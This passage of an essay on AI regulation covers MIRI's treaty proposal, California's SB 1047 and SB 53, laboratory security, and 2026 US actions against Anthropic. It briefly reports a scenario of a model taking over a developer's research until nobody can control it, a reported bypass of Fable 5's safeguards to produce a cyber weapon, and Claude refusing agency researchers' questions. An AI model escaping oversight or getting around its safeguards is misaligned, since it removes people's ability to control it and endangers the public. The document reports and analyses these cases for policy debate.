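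Others had begun to fill in such details two years earlier. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft moratorium that borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. A month after the superintelligence statement, MIRI's researchers published a more detailed proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that could halt progress towards superintelligence for decades.

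Under the draft, countries would forbid training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Several companies have already trained models well above this cap. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the cap allows. Owners could keep running existing models. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

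The draft also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues call "normally a bad idea". They think a limit on chips would not last without these restrictions. According to an estimate they cite, better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100 chips can perform that many in about a week, so people could then legally train what the treaty forbids today. Regulators could keep lowering the thresholds, but they would eventually have to monitor home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The 2017 invention of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, may alone have saved about two years' worth of computing.

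Article VIII therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and on training methods that escape monitoring. An international office would sort this research into controlled work, which governments would monitor, and prohibited work, which they would have to prevent. Countries would also have to stop assisting prohibited research, including by teaching or publishing it. Specialized work in fields such as drug discovery would remain unrestricted. Scher and colleagues cite the "born secret" doctrine in nuclear physics as a precedent.

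### Four premises and a calculation

Yudkowsky, Bostrom and MIRI differ on many details, but the case for policing AI developers rests on four claims:

1. Some AI research could cause mass harm that nobody can reverse.
2. Voluntary restraint fails, because a single developer that carries on can cause the harm.
3. Authorities can detect the work.
4. Penalties, or the threat of force, would deter most people from doing it.

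The first two explain why someone might want a ban, and the last two are needed for a ban to work. The number of developers matters because the overall risk grows with each one. Suppose 20 independent groups each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Each has a 98 per cent chance of avoiding one, so the chance that all 20 do is 0.98 to the power of 20, or about 67 per cent, which leaves a 33 per cent chance of at least one disaster.

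| Invented case | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| 20 groups at 2% each | 33% |
| 20 groups at 1% each | 18% |
| 5 groups at 2% each | 10% |
| 5 groups at 2% each and 2 hidden groups at 10% each | 27% |
| 5 groups at 2% each and 3 hidden groups at 10% each | 34% |

Rules that make every group twice as safe reduce the risk to 18 per cent, and rules that leave only five groups reduce it to 10 per cent. But if a ban leads two groups to work in secret and take less care, most of the benefit disappears. If three groups do so, the risk is slightly higher than with no ban.

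The calculation assumes that whether one group causes a disaster has no bearing on whether another does. Real developers use similar methods and hire from one another, so they might all make the same mistake. In the extreme case, either every group causes a disaster or none does. The overall risk is then 2 per cent whether there are 20 groups or five, so closing 15 of them doesn't reduce it, although halving the danger of the shared method still halves it. The calculation also assumes that closing some groups doesn't change how careful the others are.

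### Whether the danger is real

The most important objection is to the first premise. Lawfare, in a review of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, called its central thesis unproven. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organizations adopt new tools slowly. They expected people to keep control of AI through familiar means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do.

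Scher and colleagues answer that a ban does not require certainty, because even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. They add that nuclear regulators guard against accidents that are far less likely and would kill far fewer people.

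The comparison with nuclear power is only partly convincing. Engineers can estimate the risk of a reactor accident from tests of its parts and from past failures, while the 10 per cent figure comes from opinions about machines that nobody has built. But if the pessimists are right, there may be no conclusive evidence until it is too late to act. People therefore have to decide how much to give up as a precaution, and the facts so far aren't enough to settle the question.

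Narayanan and Kapoor tried to avoid that choice by recommending measures that would help whether or not the pessimists are right, such as stronger cyber defences, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They called this approach resilience, and contrasted it with nonproliferation, which limits who can obtain a technology. They argued that a society that has relied on nonproliferation has few other defences if it fails even once. Scher and colleagues doubt that resilience is enough, because some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may always be cheaper than the defence against them. Even where defenders eventually win, attackers may have a head start.

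### Drawing a legal line around research

A ban on research is harder to define than a cap on computing because someone has to decide which ideas are dangerous. For example, a hospital researcher might find a way to train cancer-detection models with a tenth of the usual computing. Article VIII encourages medical applications but restricts methods that make general-purpose AI much cheaper to train, and the researcher's method might do both. Under the draft, the international office could answer questions about borderline cases and change the categories as the science changed. That helps researchers who ask, but American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids. A definition that officials keep revising is more vulnerable to this challenge than a fixed limit on operations.

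In the United States, free speech law adds a further difficulty, since the *Junger* ruling protects source code but leaves room to regulate what the code does. A government could defend a limit on training runs as a restriction on the use of machines and electricity that suppresses no ideas. A ban on teaching or publishing an algorithm would restrict speech directly and reopen the constitutional question that the *Progressive* case left unsettled. Relying more on hardware limits would reduce a government's need to win the constitutional argument, but according to MIRI's own reasoning, those limits weaken each year if research continues.

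### Work that moves abroad or underground

The second premise, that one defector is enough, is also an argument against policing by a single country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused, developers elsewhere would catch up in only a couple of years. They therefore want almost every state to join, with access to chips to reward members and sanctions for states that refuse.

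Their reply is logically sound but depends on cooperation that doesn't exist. They accept that neither government is worried enough to sign, and suggest starting with smaller steps such as transparency measures. Until the governments cooperate, a national ban would at best give safety researchers a little more time. At worst, it would give the lead to developers under a government that cares less about safety, so there would be fewer groups developing AI but each would pose a greater risk on average.

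A ban could also drive work underground at home, an objection Kurzweil raised against Joy. The largest projects would be difficult to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips because of its size and power use. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect those below 100 to be hard to find. Enforcement would also be easier because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. The third premise is well supported for frontier training in 2025, but weaker for any future method that needs few chips.

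### Surveillance and the concentration of power

Satellites can help find chips, which give off heat and draw power, but they can't detect ideas, so governments would rely on intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers to enforce the limits on research. MIRI's team thinks this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Bostrom's panopticon would monitor far more people, but governments would still be tracking scientists because of what they know. Less systematic attention during the China Initiative frightened scientists of Chinese descent who had broken no law.

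*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposed narrower monitoring, aimed at companies. In one of its scenarios, a developer under pressure from competitors lets a new model take over much of its research, and the work accelerates until nobody can control it. Some employees are alarmed but don't know whom to tell. Satellites couldn't detect the problem because nothing has changed outside the building. The paper proposed that officials regularly interview employees at frontier developers, staff a hotline with experts and place inspectors inside companies, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. Officials could learn a great deal this way without making any research illegal.

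Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine learning research group fast.ai, made a broader objection in "AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment" (2023). He argued that nobody can make a general-purpose model safe during development, because the harm depends on how people use it, as with a computer or a pen. He warned that regulators who insisted on safety would end up restricting access to the full models, leaving a few companies and governments with far more powerful tools than everyone else. People who wanted power would then compete to control those tools. Howard preferred to regulate how people use AI and to keep the technology open.

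Scher and colleagues reply that the present course would concentrate power much further. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They argue that a ban would prevent this, and that narrowly defined legal powers and oversight by several countries would limit abuse by the enforcers. But the draft's executive council would begin with two members, the United States and China. The safeguards are also less developed than the powers they are meant to restrain. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests using AI monitors whose memories are wiped after each check, but lists the design of such a system as a question for future research.

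Howard's objection is stronger against licensing than against a complete halt. Licensing lets approved companies keep building more capable models while shutting out everyone else, but under MIRI's draft nobody may build them. The draft creates a different problem, because someone must decide when the danger has passed. The conditions it suggests for that decision include years of success in making AI behave as intended and an expert consensus that the methods work. Hobson and Corry's warning about measures with no natural stopping point applies, since the officials who run a ban may never feel sure enough to end it.

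### Deterrence before and after a disaster

Criminologists have generally found that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. This supports the fourth premise in cases where detection is easy. A company with a large data centre, shareholders and a bank account has a lot to lose and can't hide. A state has less to fear from courts, which is why Yudkowsky's proposal ultimately relies on airstrikes.

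Punishment after a disaster works much less well. No fine can take more than a company owns, and nobody can be prosecuted after human extinction. Developers who believe their system is safe won't expect to be fined. If the harm is irreversible, the law has to forbid an earlier step, such as training above a limit or skipping a required test. Such a law will punish some people whose work would never have hurt anyone. Societies accept this for drunk driving, but the police can measure blood alcohol and know from many crashes how it affects driving. The number of training operations is as easy to measure, but nobody knows what number makes a model dangerous.

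### The cost to safety research

Some people who worry about AI oppose a pause because it might stop the research that would make AI safe. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) argues that alignment, the work of making AI follow human intentions, is almost inseparable from making AI more capable. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose system to experiment on and relied mostly on theory and toy examples. A long pause might put them in a similar position again.

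MIRI's draft would leave existing models available, so researchers could keep experimenting on systems far more capable than GPT-3. They would lose the chance to learn from each new generation, and the research ban might cover some useful techniques because they also improve performance. MIRI's team accepts this loss because it thinks early human-level systems might not be trustworthy enough to help solve the problem. The disagreement is partly about whether lessons from weaker models will still hold for much stronger ones. If they will, stopping early sacrifices less, because researchers already have good material to work with; otherwise, researchers can only learn what they need from more dangerous systems.

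### SB 1047 and the threat of jail

Most of these arguments concerned proposed treaties. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced Senate Bill 1047, which gave both sides a specific text to argue about. The final version covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times MIRI's later cap. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms". These included cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage and mass deaths from biological weapons. The bill did not ban any research or require a licence.

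Early versions of the bill required a senior officer of the company to certify compliance "under penalty of perjury". In June 2024 the start-up investor Y Combinator and a number of start-up founders warned in a letter that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. Wiener replied on 1 July that this was false.

The bill's perjury provision threatened people who lied to the state, but not those who failed to predict misuse. In California, perjury means wilfully stating as true something important that the speaker knows to be false, and it carries up to four years in prison. Suppose an officer certifies that the company tested a model for knowledge of biological weapons. If the officer knew that nobody had run the tests, the officer could go to prison. If the tests took place but missed a danger, and a terrorist later uses the model, the officer has not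 committed perjury.

The critics still had grounds for a narrower concern, that an innocent person can lose a great deal before a court confirms that they acted legally. To tell an honest mistake from a lie, investigators have to find out what a company officer knew, and that can take years. The cases against Anming Hu and Gang Chen, both professors, collapsed only after seriously damaging their lives. An AI executive would have had more money and better lawyers than most professors, but would still have faced this risk.

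Wiener and his colleagues removed the perjury clause in August, along with a proposed new state agency. They also limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties for violations that had not caused harm or created an imminent threat. For those that had, the fine could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 per cent for later violations. The claim about jail continued to circulate, and in September a commentary from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, listed it among misrepresentations of the bill.

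Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether people used a model in a high-risk setting. He did not mention prison. The jail claim may have hardened opposition among start-ups, but there is no good evidence that it caused the veto.

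Exactly a year later Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, and they must not retaliate against employees who raise concerns. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Developers face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can enforce.

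For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's income, so the fine alone is a weak deterrent. The reports and protected employees may matter more, since they could reveal problems that regulators would otherwise miss. Anyone who accepts all four premises will find SB 53 far too mild, because a company can obey it and still build a system nobody can control. But the law's duties would also be useful against ordinary harms, so people who doubt the first premise can still support it.

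## 2024 to 2026: the federal government guards the laboratories

While California's lawmakers treated frontier developers as a possible source of harm, officials in Washington and their advisers worried more that someone would steal from those companies. They came to see a few private laboratories as national assets, much as the government had seen its own weapons laboratories after 1945. In 2026 the federal government also began to decide who could use the laboratories' models.

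### Proposals to lock down the laboratories

Leopold Aschenbrenner set out the case for guarding the laboratories in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published in June 2024, two months after OpenAI dismissed him. He extended past trends in computing power and algorithms, and thought it plausible that by 2027 models could do the work of an AI researcher. A company could then run millions of copies at once and might make ten years of progress in one. He argued that the first country to reach that point would gain a decisive military advantage, but that a spy who stole the weights or the main algorithms shortly beforehand could give another country much of that advantage.

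Aschenbrenner thought the companies guarded these secrets about as well as any start-up, and expected China to obtain the most important ones within a year or two. In his view no private company could hold off a determined intelligence service. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the government would be running a project like the one that built the atomic bomb, with researchers working in secure facilities.

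Each step of this argument depends on the one before. Someone who gave each of three steps (automated researchers by about 2027, a sudden acceleration, a decisive military advantage) a 70 per cent chance of following from the last would give all three together only a 34 per cent chance. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accepted the premises for the sake of argument and drew the opposite conclusion. They argued that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, a rival about to lose the race would have a strong reason to attack first, and the leader would be rushing to build something it might not control. Aschenbrenner also gained a financial interest in the subject when he founded an investment fund that bets on AI.

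RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government, tried to define adequate protection for AI models. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues listed 38 ways to steal a model, from bribing employees to tampering with hardware. They then defined five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
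|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading intelligence service on routine business | A hundred experts, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The same service, with the model as a top priority | A thousand experts, several years, $1 billion |

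Nevo and colleagues thought that nobody could yet build a Level 5 system, and that doing so would take years of research and help from national security agencies. This is the best argument for government involvement, because a company can't buy that protection at any price. The levels rest on expert judgement, though, since nobody can mount a billion-dollar attack to test a defence. Strict security also slows researchers down and, like MIRI's secrecy, makes their work harder for outsiders to check.

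In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional advisory body, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its first recommendation. It proposed long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and a priority claim on scarce supplies. Its report presented little evidence that China's government was racing to build AGI.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, rejected the commission's plan. They argued that China would notice such a project and sabotage it rather than wait to lose. Since the United States could do the same to China, they expected a stand-off, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to pull far ahead could expect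 spying, then cyberattacks on its training runs and finally strikes on its data centres. They also wanted governments to track AI chips and keep model weights away from terrorists.

Critics such as the forecaster Peter Wildeford doubted the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is visible and everyone knows what will follow, but a government can't easily tell how close a foreign laboratory is to superintelligence, so it might strike too early or too late. Destroying one data centre may only delay work that continues elsewhere. The strategy also conflicts with the aim of Level 5 security, because a state can't deter a rival by threatening to sabotage a laboratory it can't get into.

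### The case of Linwei Ding

The first major prosecution for stealing AI secrets was of an insider, Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its supercomputing data centres. In May 2022 he began copying confidential files into a notes program on his company laptop. He converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Google's checks did not detect this for more than a year. Meanwhile, Ding agreed to become chief technology officer of a start-up in Beijing and then founded his own company in Shanghai, without telling Google about either. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building so that he appeared to be at work.

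Prosecutors charged him in March 2024 with four counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2025 they expanded the case to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. To show that he meant to benefit the Chinese state, they relied partly on his application to a talent programme in Shanghai, in which he had promised to help China build computing infrastructure that matched the world's best. His lawyers argued that documents open to thousands of Google employees were not secrets. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on all fourteen counts. The law allows up to fifteen years in prison for each espionage count and ten for each theft count.

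The evidence against Ding was much stronger than in the cases against Anming Hu and Gang Chen. Prosecutors had thousands of copied pages, whereas Hu and Chen faced charges over what they had left off forms. The case supports RAND's concern about insiders, since Ding needed no sophisticated hacking. But he took designs for chips and the software that links them, not model weights, so the case is weak evidence of how well companies protect the weights.

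A bill by Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, would have made far more conduct criminal, but it did not become law. Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act in January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released its R1 model. It would have banned imports of Chinese AI, exports of American AI to China and joint research with Chinese institutions, with prison terms of up to twenty years for violating the trade bans. Critics pointed out that downloading DeepSeek's open-weight model might count as an import. Ding had taken his employer's property, but the bill would have applied even to people who worked only with public material.

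### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the government came into conflict with Anthropic, one of the companies it wanted to protect. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. The company's terms ruled out two uses. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) describes them as mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

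Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its chronology from a later court opinion. In January Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the term. The company refused, and on 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk". On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

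Laws on supply-chain risk let the department exclude a supplier whose products someone could use to sabotage or spy on its systems. Hegseth used two such laws against Anthropic, which had to challenge each use in a separate court (Anthropic, 2026). The outcomes differed because the laws define the risk differently.

Under the first law, the risk must come from an "adversary". In August Rita Lin, a federal district judge in California, ruled for Anthropic and permanently barred the government from enforcing that designation. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that she wrote that officials could not "impose sweeping penalties based principally on Anthropic's critique of the Administration's views".

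The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and read ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was involved. It pointed out that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. A refusal during combat might cost lives. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent, which the department had not shown.

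Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* adds that the department had skipped steps the law requires before an exclusion, but the majority considered the error harmless. The majority also found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements on AI safety. Lin had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Hegseth's motive from the same record.

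By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the appeals court's decision, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The designation stands during the challenge, so the department can still tell contractors to remove Claude from their work for it. A department may choose not to buy a product whose limits it dislikes, and a commander has good reason to want software that won't refuse an order. But National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the ruling also lets officials use a law aimed at hostile suppliers against American companies whose terms of use conflict with the government's needs.

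### The order and the memorandum of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. President Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI in May but called off the ceremony, saying he disliked parts of the text. He signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) describes the final order as narrower than the May version. Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) calls it nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May. Both could be right if the main change was to the length of the government's review. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* notes that companies had argued a longer review would slow their releases.

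In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the government refuses to burden companies with regulation and promises to protect their intellectual property from adversaries. The order directs the NSA to use a classified method to test models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order also tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

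The order does not require developers to take part. Section 3(c) states that the section does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It does not limit any power officials have to require permission under other laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a voluntary scheme would miss dangerous models if major developers stayed out, and that a central store of sensitive details about models and their weaknesses would attract attackers.

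Three days later Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to make sure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly change a system they depend on. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with these policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. Fudan University cites an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that links the rule against company interference to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

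The memorandum also deals with theft. Four officials, including the defence secretary and the director of the NSA, were to set up partnerships by early October with "willing" companies to protect the companies' most advanced technology. They could share intelligence on threats, help to vet staff and strengthen the security of data centres. Their concerns included distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. Physical security can't prevent this, because the copier needs only an account. The government was also to write a classified annex within 90 days.

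EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) criticizes the memorandum for giving only "lip service" to civil liberties. The memorandum tells agencies to respect constitutional rights and forbids unlawful surveillance, but the public cannot check whether its annex weakens those limits.

### Why Anthropic switched off Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a general-use version of its most powerful type of model. On 12 June the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as an export control directive that barred every foreign national, including the company's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched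 both models off for everyone.

The government therefore caused the suspension, although it had ordered only part of it. The evidence for this comes from the government as well as the company. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026), and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later publicly withdrew it.

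*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the two sides' disagreement over whether the danger justified the order. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could produce a working cyber weapon. He said officials acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had exposed a few minor, known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It also said the government had given it only verbal evidence. Outsiders can't settle the question without the technical findings, but according to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. If those models were equally capable, the danger alone does not explain why officials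 singled out Anthropic.

Rozenshtein thought the order probably rested on the 2018 export control law. That law lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, immediately and without public comment. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but it had never enforced export controls against access to an AI model.

The legal difficulty is whether using a model counts as an export. A person in Paris who types a question into Fable receives an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Rozenshtein suggested that the answer itself might be controlled technology if it helped someone build a cyber weapon. An essay in the Harvard Law Review objects that the letter required a licence for the models and did not mention particular answers. The essay also considers the risk of distillation, which means copying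 a model through its answers. A determined engineer can sometimes work out how a program operates by studying its machine code, yet export law doesn't treat the sale of that code as a release of the design. By the same reasoning, the mere possibility of distillation would not turn access into an export.

No court ruled on these arguments, because the government lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively. Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his statement that "a license is no longer required" for the two models.

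Critics say the order harmed the security it was meant to protect. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic affairs, argues that it took a useful tool away from people who defend computer networks. A War on the Rocks commentary on the episode warned that every unpredictable interruption gives customers a reason to switch to Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as good.

### From a voluntary review to permission

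Two weeks after the order, OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it first offered the model only to a small group of partners it had told officials about. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. In early August officials reportedly finished the framework the June order called for, but they did not publish it.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result a de facto licensing system. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that OpenAI could hardly treat the government's request as optional after seeing what had just happened to Anthropic. Because the rules are secret, he says, a president could delay one company's model and approve a competitor's, or give one political party early access before an election. In *The Many Open Questions*, published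 by Lawfare in October 2026, Conner wrote that the public still didn't know which models the framework covered or whether it restricted sharing with foreign governments.

Conner opposes the administration in general, and he offers no evidence that officials have abused the framework as he describes. But Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* also concluded in June that developers now needed permission to release a frontier model. Strictly speaking, licensing existed only for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for 18 days. Companies could still legally release any other model without approval, but they risked receiving a similar letter. Under a published licensing law, developers would at least know which tests to pass and how to appeal. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both asked for a fixed process to replace case-by-case decisions.

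On 29 September Trump announced an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

Five days later Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026) reported that the group will coordinate federal work on AI and answer to Trump and his chief of staff. It has 120 days to produce a report, which is due in early February 2027. Its members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies that mislead the public. The group therefore brings together people responsible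 for guarding AI developers, buying from them and policing them.

| Measure in 2026 | Compulsory | Voluntary | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, 2 June | Tasks and deadlines for agencies | Government access to models before release | The tests of cyber capabilities |
| NSPM-11, 5 June | Ending contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, unless an agency grants a waiver | Government help with laboratory security | An annex |
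| Commerce Department letter, 12 June | A licence before any foreign national could use two Anthropic models, until 30 June | Nothing | The letter, which the government did not publish when it sent it |
| Release framework, August | Nothing on paper | Review before release | The whole text |
| Accord with six companies, 29 September | Nothing | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No secret part is known |
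| Super Intelligence Force, 4 October | A report within 120 days | Consultation with companies and the public | It is not yet clear what the group will publish |

Some security specialists want the president to go further than NSPM-11, which offers help only to companies that want it. In November *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argued that Washington must treat the security of frontier laboratories as its own responsibility and "not a private business decision". The case for compulsion is that a company weighs the cost of security only against its own losses from a theft, while much of the harm would fall on others. But officials who control a laboratory's security could also influence whom it hires and what it shares, and the treatment of Anthropic gives companies a reason to fear how an administration might use that influence.

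### Security as an argument against regulation

Companies and officials have also used the rivalry with China to argue against other kinds of rules. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws and freedom to train on copyrighted work. The company warned that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could use such material and American ones could not. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws, citing a race with adversaries. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court.

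The legal scholar Gilad Abiri disputes this reasoning in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He argues that if each government drops its safety rules because the other might, both end up less safe and neither gains much ground. In his view, AI spreads too quickly for deregulation to give either country a lasting lead. By one measure he cites, the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. He adds that clear rules can help innovation by reducing uncertainty, and that unsafe models weaken a country's security by helping terrorists and propagandists.

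Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, make a related criticism in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). Engineers judge nuclear plants and weapons systems against limits on acceptable risk that predate AI. A critical system in an airliner, for instance, must be expected to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and some AI safety groups have replaced such limits with vaguer tests of their own, and have used talk of an arms race to get unreliable models into military use. They want general-purpose models to meet the same standards as other defence equipment.

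Defenders of the race reply that losing it would itself be dangerous. Vice-President JD Vance said in 2025 that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might end up living under Chinese-controlled AI. Bostrom had argued that a comfortable lead gives a laboratory time for safety tests, and Aschenbrenner applied the same argument to countries. Abiri's figures are only a partial answer to these arguments because they compare chatbots' scores, and a small gap could still matter a great deal if AI began to speed up its own development.

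But the reply supports guarding secrets much more strongly than it supports abolishing rules. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead. A rival that steals the weights of their best model may wipe out the whole lead. A 30-day test before release delays sales by a month, but it may not reduce the technical lead at all, because the company's researchers can work on the next model in the meantime. The Trump administration accepted roughly this trade-off when it asked for up to 30 days' access. The reply is also stronger against a rule that stops training than against one that requires tests or reports.

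Britain moved towards the language of security, but with fewer powers. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office. The institute tests models with developers' permission and can't block a release. In June 2025 Lutnick renamed the American equivalent the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". In June 2026 his department sent the letter that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5. British testers had helped to check the model's safeguards before its launch, but they too lost the right to use it because they were foreign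 nationals.

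## 2026: investigators, prosecutors and courts turn to AI developers

While federal officials were guarding AI laboratories against spies, state officials began to investigate the companies that ran them. Florida opened a criminal inquiry into OpenAI in April 2026. By December nine states had sued the company, and four non-profits had asked a court in San Francisco to stop five developers from building more capable models. Most of these cases rely on laws against misleading customers or endangering the public. Criminal law is hard to apply when an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little human direction, causes damage that nobody at the company intended.

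### Florida's criminal inquiry and lawsuit

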